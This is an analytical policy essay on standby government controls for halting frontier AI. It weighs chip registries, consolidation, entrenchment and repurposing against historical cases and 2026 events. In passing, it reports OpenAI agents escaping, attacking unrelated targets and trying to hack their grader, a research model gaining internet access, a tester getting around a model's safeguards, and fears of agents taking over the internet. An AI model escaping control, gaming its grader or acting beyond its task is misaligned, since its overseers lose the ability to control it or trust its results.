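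The register may still grow, because a law from December 2025 requires the agency to register young men automatically by December 2026 (ABC News, *What to know about the automatic system to register young men*, 2026). Opponents of the draft make much the same argument as Volokh. Their leaflet *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft?!* (2026) says that millions of men have failed or refused to register, which has made a draft "practically impossible," and that a fuller database would make one "more possible." *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for 'Automatic' Draft Registration* (Hasbrouck, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew its proposed rules on 23 July 2026, after the White House had held them for almost four months. As of 27 November, the agency had published no details of the program.

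Nuclear testing is a looser comparison, because using the standby power would mean starting something instead of stopping it. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. President Clinton then ordered the weapons laboratories to stay able to resume testing within two to three years, and in 1995 he made that readiness a condition of supporting a treaty to ban all tests. Being ready to test therefore made it easier for him to support a ban. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered testing to start again, but his energy secretary soon said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, and none had taken place by the end of that year.

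| Standby power | Who could trigger it | Who would bear the direct cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and wage controls, 1970 | The president alone | Businesses, workers and landlords | Used after one year |
| Credit controls, 1969 | The president, with the Federal Reserve writing the rules | Borrowers and lenders | Used after ten years |
| Draft registration, 1980 | The president and Congress together | Young men and their families | No draft |
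| Nuclear test readiness, 1992 | The president, after long preparation | Weapons budgets and relations with other countries | No explosive test through 2025 |

Presidents used both powers that they could trigger quickly without a vote in Congress. The burdens of those powers were spread widely and not obvious at first, whereas a draft requires identifiable people to risk their lives. A 1979 bill that never reached the Senate floor would have made the Credit Control Act more like the draft by requiring Congress to approve any use of it.

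A halt of frontier AI would fall between these cases. A few rich and well-organized companies would suffer first, but the losses would spread beyond them. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Nixon's freeze pleased voters before its harms appeared, whereas share prices could fall within hours of a halt. This should make a president reluctant to order one in calm conditions, though it would matter less after an accident that frightened the public.

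### Why four cases give no rate

These four cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that governments use about half of their standby powers. People remember the price freeze and the credit controls because presidents used them, and they know about the other two because using them would be so serious. Many forgotten emergency powers have never been used.

The answer also depends on which powers are counted. These four were available but unused for a combined total of about 90 years: one for price controls, ten for credit controls, 46 for draft registration and 33 for nuclear testing. Two uses in 90 years is about 2 percent a year, which would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of use over a decade. Counting only the two economic powers gives two uses in 11 years, or 18 percent a year, which would imply roughly a six-in-seven chance over a decade.

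None of these figures measures momentum, which depends on what would have happened without the power. Without it, Nixon might still have persuaded Congress to approve a freeze in 1971, though a public debate would have given companies time to raise prices first. It is also unclear which uses of such powers were mistakes. Most economists would say the price freeze was one, but a president who ordered a halt to frontier AI might never learn whether it had prevented anything.

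### What changed between July and September 2026

The summer of 2026 looks at first like an example of momentum. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July, asked only for tools. Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, one of its signatories, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) confirms the date. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably.

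But no government had built a chip registry, consolidated chips or gained a new power to halt training during those weeks, so the summer's events can't show whether having such controls creates momentum. They could show only the kind of momentum that followed the Brady Bill, in which a campaign's early success encourages people to ask for more.

Even that is hard to detect. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind, and neither is the letter. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is the escape of OpenAI's agents, which attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. He also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when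 models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that an extra year or two would be valuable now.

Commercial interest or pressure from staff could have moved Amodei without standby controls. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Amodei had a stake in how fast the race should go. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned days earlier and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." The head of alignment science at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger.

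Some of the apparent change also happened before the letter. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the escape. The day after the letter, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Some signatories who published comments with the letter already wanted a slowdown in July. Their views may not have changed, and they may have seen the letter as a mild request that more cautious colleagues could also sign.

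AI Futures may be a better example of momentum. The group spent most of the week after the letter working out proposals for limiting American frontier development, and published them at the end of that week. The letter clearly prompted this work. But AI Futures had already published Plan A, its proposal for an international slowdown, so the letter affected what the group worked on more than what it wanted.

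The shift toward slowing AI development did not become a shift toward halting it. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training." In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) replied for AI Futures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. After four months of discussing how to pace, the two sides still disagreed about a halt. The Trump administration had not moved toward one either. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

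A better test would require a government to adopt standby controls during a quiet period. If demands for a halt then rose without new incidents or a jump in capabilities, that would be good evidence that the controls create momentum toward a halt. If demands rose only after incidents, and rose just as much in countries without the controls, the incidents would be the better explanation.

### Halts that need no standby controls

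People were already proposing halts without these controls. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on new data centers months before the letter, and his bill would not depend on a chip registry. Officials can enforce a construction ban by refusing permits and grid connections, though training could continue in existing data centers.

OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its own most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. The pause began eight days after Amodei's essay, but the security failure is a much simpler explanation. OpenAI could order the pause itself, paid for it directly and decided when it had fixed enough to continue, all of which made a short pause more likely. A regulator who ordered the same pause would not lose revenue each day it continued, and might face more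 blame for ending it too soon than too late.

### Leicht's argument that pacing is coming anyway

Leicht, an AI policy writer, thinks governments will try to control the pace of frontier AI soon, whether or not anyone prepares. He expects the speed of progress to frighten politicians, either because they hear that AI is improving itself or because harmful incidents continue. He also thinks competition with China no longer keeps Congress or the president from acting alone, because the American lead is large enough. If no careful method is available, he expects officials to shut down one or two companies, ban new models or tell chief executives that AI may no longer improve itself.

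If he is right, preparation mainly changes the quality of the intervention. This effect can be large even if preparation also creates some momentum toward a halt. Suppose that when AI is not dangerous, an unprepared government has a 10 percent chance of ordering a crude halt that does 20 units of harm. If there is a 95 percent chance that AI is not dangerous, the expected harm is 0.95 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.9. Now suppose preparation raises the chance of a halt to 14 percent but makes the halt more orderly. The expected harm is lower as long as the orderly halt does less than about 14.3 units of harm. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a person can believe in momentum and still want preparation.

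Leicht even presents pacing as a policy for people who want rapid progress. He thinks the worst outcome for them is a crackdown that comes close to nationalizing AI, and that this is more likely if the technology gets far ahead of the government's ability to respond. Slower development could reduce the demand for drastic measures and give companies that defend against cyberattacks time to catch up. He does not extend this argument to a pause, because he thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

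His forecast is plausible, but the case for preparation requires it to be almost certain. Sanders's bill and New York's pause on permits show that some politicians will act without sophisticated tools. Bessent's remark is evidence that others won't act at all, at least while they fear China more than AI. Suppose the chance of a crude halt were only 2 percent without preparation, and preparation replaced it with a 6 percent chance of an orderly one. Expected harm would then rise unless an orderly halt did less than a third as much harm as a crude one.

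The prepared tool must also replace the crude one. In 1980, credit controls did not replace high interest rates. Preparation must also provide the right tool. Leicht describes three kinds of pacing: limits on resources such as computing power, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and direct limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He would combine all three in sequence, and warns that limits on resources, though easy to measure, seem fairly easy to game. A government that built only a chip registry and a way to shut the chips off would be better prepared for the blunt halt he wants to avoid than for the pacing he recommends.

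## Whether the controls protect the largest AI companies from competition

Standby controls could do lasting harm even if no government ever orders a halt. Many critics expect entrenchment, meaning that the controls would strengthen the leading AI companies against present and future rivals. This harm could begin as soon as the controls do, but it was not counted in the invented example of option value.

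George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called capture. One of the things they want most is control over who may enter the market. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new major carrier start since 1938.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose a service costs small companies $10 to supply and the leading company $6. The small companies' costs set the price at $10, so the leader earns $4 on each sale. A new rule then adds $1 to the leader's costs and $3 to everyone else's. The price rises to $13 and the leader earns $6 a sale, so its profit grows as long as it keeps more than two-thirds of its sales.

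### Compliance costs

A fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. At $40,000 a chip, a company with 100,000 chips owns $4 billion of hardware and one with 2,000 owns $80 million. If an inspected site needs a security team that costs $2 million a year, that is 0.05 percent of the value of the larger company's chips and 2.5 percent for the smaller one. Registration would cost far less. If the forms took $20,000 of staff time each year, that would be 0.025 percent of the value of the smaller company's chips.

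Rules that leave a lot to officials' judgment also put smaller companies at a disadvantage that is harder to measure, because a company with lawyers and a Washington office can argue its case better. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critique of compute regulation, accepts that limits based on an objective measure, such as the total number of operations, could apply fairly to every company, but it predicts that a licensing agency would develop double standards that favor established ones. Amodei has recently preferred capability thresholds to caps on compute, as Parekh (2026) described in *AI*. By the critique's reasoning, such thresholds carry more risk of entrenching established companies, since a qualified agency would have to judge each model's capabilities and safeguards.

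### Renting from a competitor

Consolidation could make smaller developers depend on their rivals. According to the think tank Brookings, three companies have roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, and all three also compete in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, though they use some of it for cloud services and other internal work. A university that had to move its chips off its premises might end up renting from a company whose models compete with the university's.

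Suppose a host can run a chip for $2 an hour and a university can run one for $2.50. The host can't charge the university more than $2.50, or the university would run its own chips. If a consolidation rule raised the university's cost to $4, the host could charge nearly that much, unless another host offered less. The host could also give its own researchers the newest chips first, and it would know when a tenant was preparing a large training run.

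A company that depends on rivals for compute can still succeed. Anthropic became a leading AI developer while renting chips from Google and Amazon. But both had also invested in Anthropic, and it was a large enough customer to bargain with them. A department with 2,000 chips is too small to bargain, so the number of competing hosts would matter much more to it.

### What a halt would freeze

A halt could preserve the existing ranking of companies, depending on where officials set the limit. Suppose the leading company has trained a model with 10^27 operations and its nearest rival has used 10^26. If a halt bans new runs above 10^26, the leader can keep selling a model that no other company is allowed to match in training compute, and it no longer has to pay for the next one. If the limit is 10^27, the rival can use as much compute as the leader did, and the leader cannot use more.

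The 1986 limit on machine guns let owners keep the guns they already had, and those guns have since become many times more expensive. Officials who halted AI development could avoid making existing models more valuable in the same way by applying the limit to models already in use, but customers who depended on those models would object.

Companies that are behind may therefore have more to gain from a halt than the leader. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says China might accept joint regulation with the United States partly because an "enforced tie" would favor the country that is losing. The same logic applies to companies, as long as the law lets them catch up. New entrants are in a worse position, because investors have little reason to fund a company that may only match established ones.

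### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison for standby controls because it applied to companies of every size and economists could watch the market change. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg used an automated browser throughout 2018 to visit more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be in France. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and counting visitors.

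A week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its vendors from about 14.5 to 12.4, or roughly 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage share of all the links between sites and vendors and adding up the squares. A monopoly would score 10,000 on this index. The score rose from 146 to 171, or about 17 percent.

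Both scores are low, partly because the calculation puts every kind of service into one market and counts Google's products as separate vendors. Google's products together had 28.8 percent of all links before the law and 31.9 percent a week after. Counted as one vendor, Google alone would have contributed about 829 points to the score before and 1,018 after.

Google and Facebook account for the increase in concentration. Concentration among all the other vendors fell by about 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. The law also affected both companies, with Google Analytics falling from 78 to 72 percent of sites, but both ended up with a larger share of a smaller market.

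The effect mostly faded within seven months, though not in advertising:

| Type of vendor | Change in concentration after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Privacy compliance | +4.9% | +56.5% |

Weak enforcement may explain much of the market's quick recovery. Regulators issued no major fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national data-protection authorities said they lacked the resources they needed. Websites may have added vendors back after seeing others do so without penalty. Advertising, which regulators watched most closely, stayed more concentrated. A government would presumably enforce chip controls more strictly, so the controls' effects on competition could last longer.

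The later figures are also less certain than the first ones, because websites had been adding vendors for years before the law and Johnson and colleagues had no group of sites that was clearly unaffected to use for comparison. They also did not observe prices, so the study shows that large vendors gained share but not that anyone paid more.

The study shows that customers left small vendors, but not whether paperwork ruined those vendors, so it is better evidence about consolidation than about registration. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors for their better product or lower legal risk. They found that concentration rose by a similar amount whether or not a site used software to ask visitors for consent, so visitors' choices seem to have mattered little. Like the websites, a university looking for a declared data center might prefer the biggest host,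 even if a smaller one were legal and cheaper.

The last row of the table shows a smaller risk. Very few sites used privacy-compliance vendors, but their use more than doubled and the category became much more concentrated. If chip controls require special monitoring equipment, one or two suppliers could dominate that market as well.

### Whether the supporters are the ones who would gain

On the day the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, critics accused large AI companies of presenting a competitive move as caution. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called the charge unproven.

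The share of each company's staff who signed gives the charge some support. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatories from each company with its staff on LinkedIn on the evening of 28 July 2026. He counted 546 signatories out of 5,567 people at Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 out of 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 out of 10,219 at Google, including DeepMind (1.9 percent). Anthropic, which had the highest share, was ahead in the AI race at the time and so had the most to protect.

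However, Anthropic has always recruited people who worry about AI, so its employees would probably have led the count even if the company had been in third place. Google's low share doesn't fit the charge well either, because Google owns far more compute than Anthropic and would gain more from a rule that sent small developers to large hosts. The letter doesn't mention such a rule, and most employees who sign a letter don't set their company's strategy.

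Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is one of the most prominent opponents of slowing down, and he has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips that a halt would leave idle. He told CBS News in September that the industry should go as fast as it can, and that there was a zero percent chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Dina noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) that weeks earlier he had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

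Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has urged the government to speed up AI development instead of restricting it, Quartz (2026) reported. In a 6,500-word essay published in August, he called concentration the biggest risk from AI, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026). Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, Platformer reported. Meta's chief scientist, however, signed the pacing letter.

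Some companies have supported both the pacing letter and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four days before the letter, Microsoft organized a statement in favor of open-weight models. It warned that relying on a few closed models "weakens competition," as Simon Willison recounted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI later signed that statement and also endorsed the pacing letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described Sam Altman as trying to keep the advantages of openness while building an emergency brake.

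Self-interest can explain all of these positions after the fact, so it is a poor guide to who is right. It is more useful for deciding which details to check. A company that wanted protection would care where officials set the threshold, whether existing models were exempt and who could operate a declared site. A company's lobbying on those points would be better evidence of its motives than its signature on a letter that mentions none of them.

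The motive behind a rule also doesn't determine its effects. European legislators did not write their data-protection law to help Google and Facebook, but both gained market share when it took effect. Conversely, a rule proposed for selfish reasons can turn out to do little harm. Stigler's argument is mainly a prediction about what happens once companies start to negotiate the details, and most of that negotiation is still to come for chip controls.

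### Letting the industry set its own pace

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

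The companies face some legal risk. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Lawyers disagree about whether existing law permits genuine safety cooperation, a question the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put to contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

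If a government runs the standby controls and orders every company to stop at the same limit, the companies don't have to agree on anything among themselves. This gives them less opportunity to divide up the market while discussing safety, though they can still lobby over the limit.

Dave Karpf argues that the industry cannot be trusted to set its own pace. He thinks Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. In particular, Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This is close to the situation Salop and Scheffman described, because Anthropic has already paid for much of what its rivals would have to start buying.

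Karpf gives most attention to Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside each AI company, with an employee's level of access. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if the industry's funders pay the evaluators as much, they won't be independent, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that depended on Enron for fees and failed to expose its fraud.

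This is a persuasive case against voluntary monitoring, but not against a public register with legal penalties, which is nearer to what Karpf wants. The government would still risk losing inspectors to better-paid jobs. But an inspector who counts machines in a building needs less specialized knowledge than someone judging whether a model is safe, and would be easier to replace. Controls that depend on simple counts are therefore somewhat harder to capture than those that depend on expert judgment.

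### Exempting small users

The usual reply to worries about compliance costs is to exempt small owners. This looks feasible because, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that owners could declare. They estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Governments could pay for it instead of charging data center owners.

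If a compute threshold exempts smaller companies, it has to be updated as training changes. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would pass 10^26 training operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule that at first covered only a few of the largest companies could therefore cover a large part of the industry within four years. Officials could raise the threshold to protect competition or lower it as training gets cheaper. Large companies could cite safety in support of lowering it, whatever their actual reasons.

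### Plan A's attempt to spread AI more widely

AI Futures designed Plan A, published as *AI 2040*, partly to prevent a concentration of power. Existing companies would keep training models under a rising ceiling on capabilities set jointly by the United States and China. The plan would also ban new open-weight models from about 2030, which would remove an important source of competition for companies that charge for access to their models.

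To compensate, Plan A has an open-algorithms rule. A company could keep its finished model private but would have to publish the research behind it, so any other company with the same amount of compute could build something comparable. Every company would work under the same compute ceiling, and other countries would receive a share of the compute in return for joining. Alexander reports in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that AI Futures predicts that, if governments adopted the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035.

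A quarter of the leader's compute is more useful to a company under a shared ceiling than in an open race. With the same methods, the company would need a year for a training run that takes the leader three months. In a race, the leader would have moved on to better models by then, but the ceiling would keep it from getting much further ahead. The two companies would therefore have similar models, although the leader could still serve four times as many customers.

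The forecast depends on governments adopting the whole plan, and Alexander concedes that they might not. A less idealistic government could pass the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out the open-algorithms rule. This seems quite likely if Stigler was right, because leading companies would fight a rule that made them publish their most valuable research, and some would welcome a ban that removed free competitors.

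A commenter on a critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* extends the point to any plan that handles the risks of AI without concentrating power. The commenter thinks every such plan has a nearly identical version that concentrates power in the hands of whoever carries it out, and that those people would always choose that version. "Always" is too strong, because the governments and companies involved are rivals and may not trust one another with the extra power. But they could still agree to exclude everyone else.

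Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures replied to the critique that the other available plans have the same problem, and that Plan A at least creates conditions in which more companies in more countries have frontier AI. He also said the plan would still work without the open-weights ban. If so, dropping the ban would be a better safeguard than hoping that governments also adopt the open-algorithms rule. Legislators who wanted both could make the ban lapse whenever the rule was not in force.

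### A registry and consolidation compared

A chip registry on its own has none of Plan A's measures for spreading AI, but it hardly needs them because it costs little, forces nobody to rent from a rival and freezes nothing. If its threshold leaves out universities and small companies, it seems unlikely to harm competition enough to outweigh a real benefit. The main danger is that leading companies might see the entries and use them to work out when a competitor was preparing a large run, or to check that their rivals were keeping to a private agreement to slow down. Officials could reduce this danger by keeping individual records confidential and publishing only totals.

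Consolidation deserves much more suspicion. Its effect depends first on who may run a declared site. If any owner who meets published standards can declare its own building, a small developer pays more for security but keeps its independence. But if officials license only a few hosts, they create the market power that Stigler warned about. Requiring hosts to charge every customer on the same terms would help, though a regulator would also have to detect subtler favors, such as earlier access to new chips. The European evidence suggests that customers might crowd into the largest sites even if the law treated every host equally.

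Consolidation would also mostly move chips that matter little for stopping the leaders. If 99 percent of AI compute is already in large data centers, forcing the remaining 1 percent to move would add little to a short halt of frontier development, while smaller owners would bear much of the cost. The remaining 1 percent matters more in a long halt, because training gets cheaper over time. A government that wants only the option of a short halt can therefore require large sites to be declared and inspected in place, and leave small owners alone.

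## Whether governments would use the controls for other ends

A government that built standby controls to prepare for a halt could later use them for other purposes. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does. By this definition, a new use counts as function creep only if it alters the system's character and the people responsible don't admit that the change needs a fresh debate.

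Repurposing means using a control for ends other than the one given when it was adopted. It includes function creep. Suppose officials set up a chip registry to prepare for a halt, and the police later begin searching it to learn which political groups own AI chips. If the officials call this routine data sharing, it is function creep. Repurposing also includes cases where a government changes a control's use openly and all at once.

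### What else the controls could do

A government that could shut off exported chips could threaten another country's data centers during a trade dispute about steel or farm goods. The US government has already used export controls on AI chips to raise money. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licenses. The government had justified the controls on national security grounds, but taking a share of the revenue does not protect national security.

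A government could also use the controls to punish a company it disliked or favor a friendly one. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May 2026 that a government that must approve AI models before release can extract concessions from their makers, because they can't earn revenue from a model until it is approved. The power to stop data centers would give officials even more leverage, because they could also cut off sales of existing models.

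To surveil users, officials would need more than a registry, because most people who use AI own no chips. They would also need records from the companies that rent out chips or sell access to models. The January 2026 export rule already requires exporters to list some intended remote users, so demanding a fuller list would not be a large step. Monitoring equipment meant to detect banned training runs could also reveal private information if it recorded what customers were computing.

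Finally, a government could use the controls to build AI faster. It could find the chips through a registry, and consolidation would already have gathered them in a few secure buildings. Five sites with 200,000 chips each would give a state AI program a million chips. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the president make companies put government orders first.

Repurposing the controls therefore need not lead to a pause. A government running its own AI program would have to stop that program to halt frontier development, so repurposing could make a halt less likely even when the danger is real. People who want a pause have at least as much reason to worry about repurposing as people who fear a pause.

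### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence so far of how an American government might use power over an AI company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the first dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

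On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. The second threat also shows that an official may want power over an AI company to use more AI rather than less.

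Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with its models after delivering them, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after imposing the ban, telling Anthropic "we are very close here." *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

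A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, from 2018 (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

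The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin ruled against the broad boycott, while the appeals court left the military and its contractors barred from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

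### The June order and what followed

The temporary ban on Claude Fable, which Scott Alexander cited as an improvised success, came while this dispute was in the courts. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

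Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that no government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. He thought the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on a type of letter it had used to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such a letter takes effect at once, without a public comment period.

The law was a poor fit. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Fable's users also receive only answers, not the model itself, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests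 that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The two sides disagreed about the reason for the order. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had gotten around Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that Hegseth celebrated the order.

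If Sacks was right, the government used the wrong law for a purpose close to that of standby controls, but if Anthropic was right, the order was an overreaction or another punishment. The letter did not show which was right, and the public saw it only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Outsiders would face the same problem with an order to halt AI training, because they could not judge whether the danger was real without seeing the evidence.

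The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was doing it at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default." On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

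President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and explicitly stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without citing an existing statute or asking Congress for a new one. But within six weeks, the administration had forced one company to withdraw its models and decided when another could fully release its own.

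In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system." The administration still had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner had made the argument at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He conceded that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he was more worried about secrecy. He wrote that a president could give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

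Those examples are hypothetical, and two companies' experiences in one summer are weak evidence of a settled system. "Licensing" is still a fair description of what OpenAI went through, because the company waited for permission and received it. No formal order was necessary, probably because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Officials could likewise get concessions through the threat of a halt without ever ordering one, and a count of halts would miss those cases.

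None of these events involved a chip registry, consolidation or a switch. Although they are evidence that officials will stretch their powers, they don't show how much more harm officials could do with better information about chips. However, the registry that the Institute for Progress wants would be kept by the same office that administers export controls. An administration that wanted to pressure a smaller company could look up its chips there.

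### An emergency law that became a tariff law

A president repurposed a much older American power after a long quiet period. President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports in August 1971, on the same evening that he froze wages and prices. Government lawyers later defended the surcharge under a 1917 law about trading with enemies in wartime. In 1977 Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to rein in the peacetime use of that law. The act lets a president regulate imports and block foreign property after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

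Presidents used the act mostly for sanctions, starting with a freeze on Iranian assets in 1979. None used it for tariffs until February 2025, when President Trump imposed them on Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs and migration. In April, he extended tariffs to most of the world, citing trade deficits. In July, he ordered tariffs on Brazil, partly because it was prosecuting its former president Jair Bolsonaro, his ally.

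On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. By then importers had paid more than $100 billion in tariffs imposed under it. Trump then imposed new tariffs under a different trade law.

The act went 47 years without being used this way, so a first decade without trouble would not show that a chip registry was safe. The attempt relied on wording that had been in the act from the start, and needed only a president willing to read it broadly. The ruling shows that courts can undo repurposing, but it came more than a year after the first tariffs. An AI company that lost its chips for a year might never catch up, even if it won in court.

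### Why other countries might stay out

Foreign governments have to consider how the United States might use the controls against them. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of hidden "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in advanced chips. The Chip Security Act had been introduced about two months earlier.

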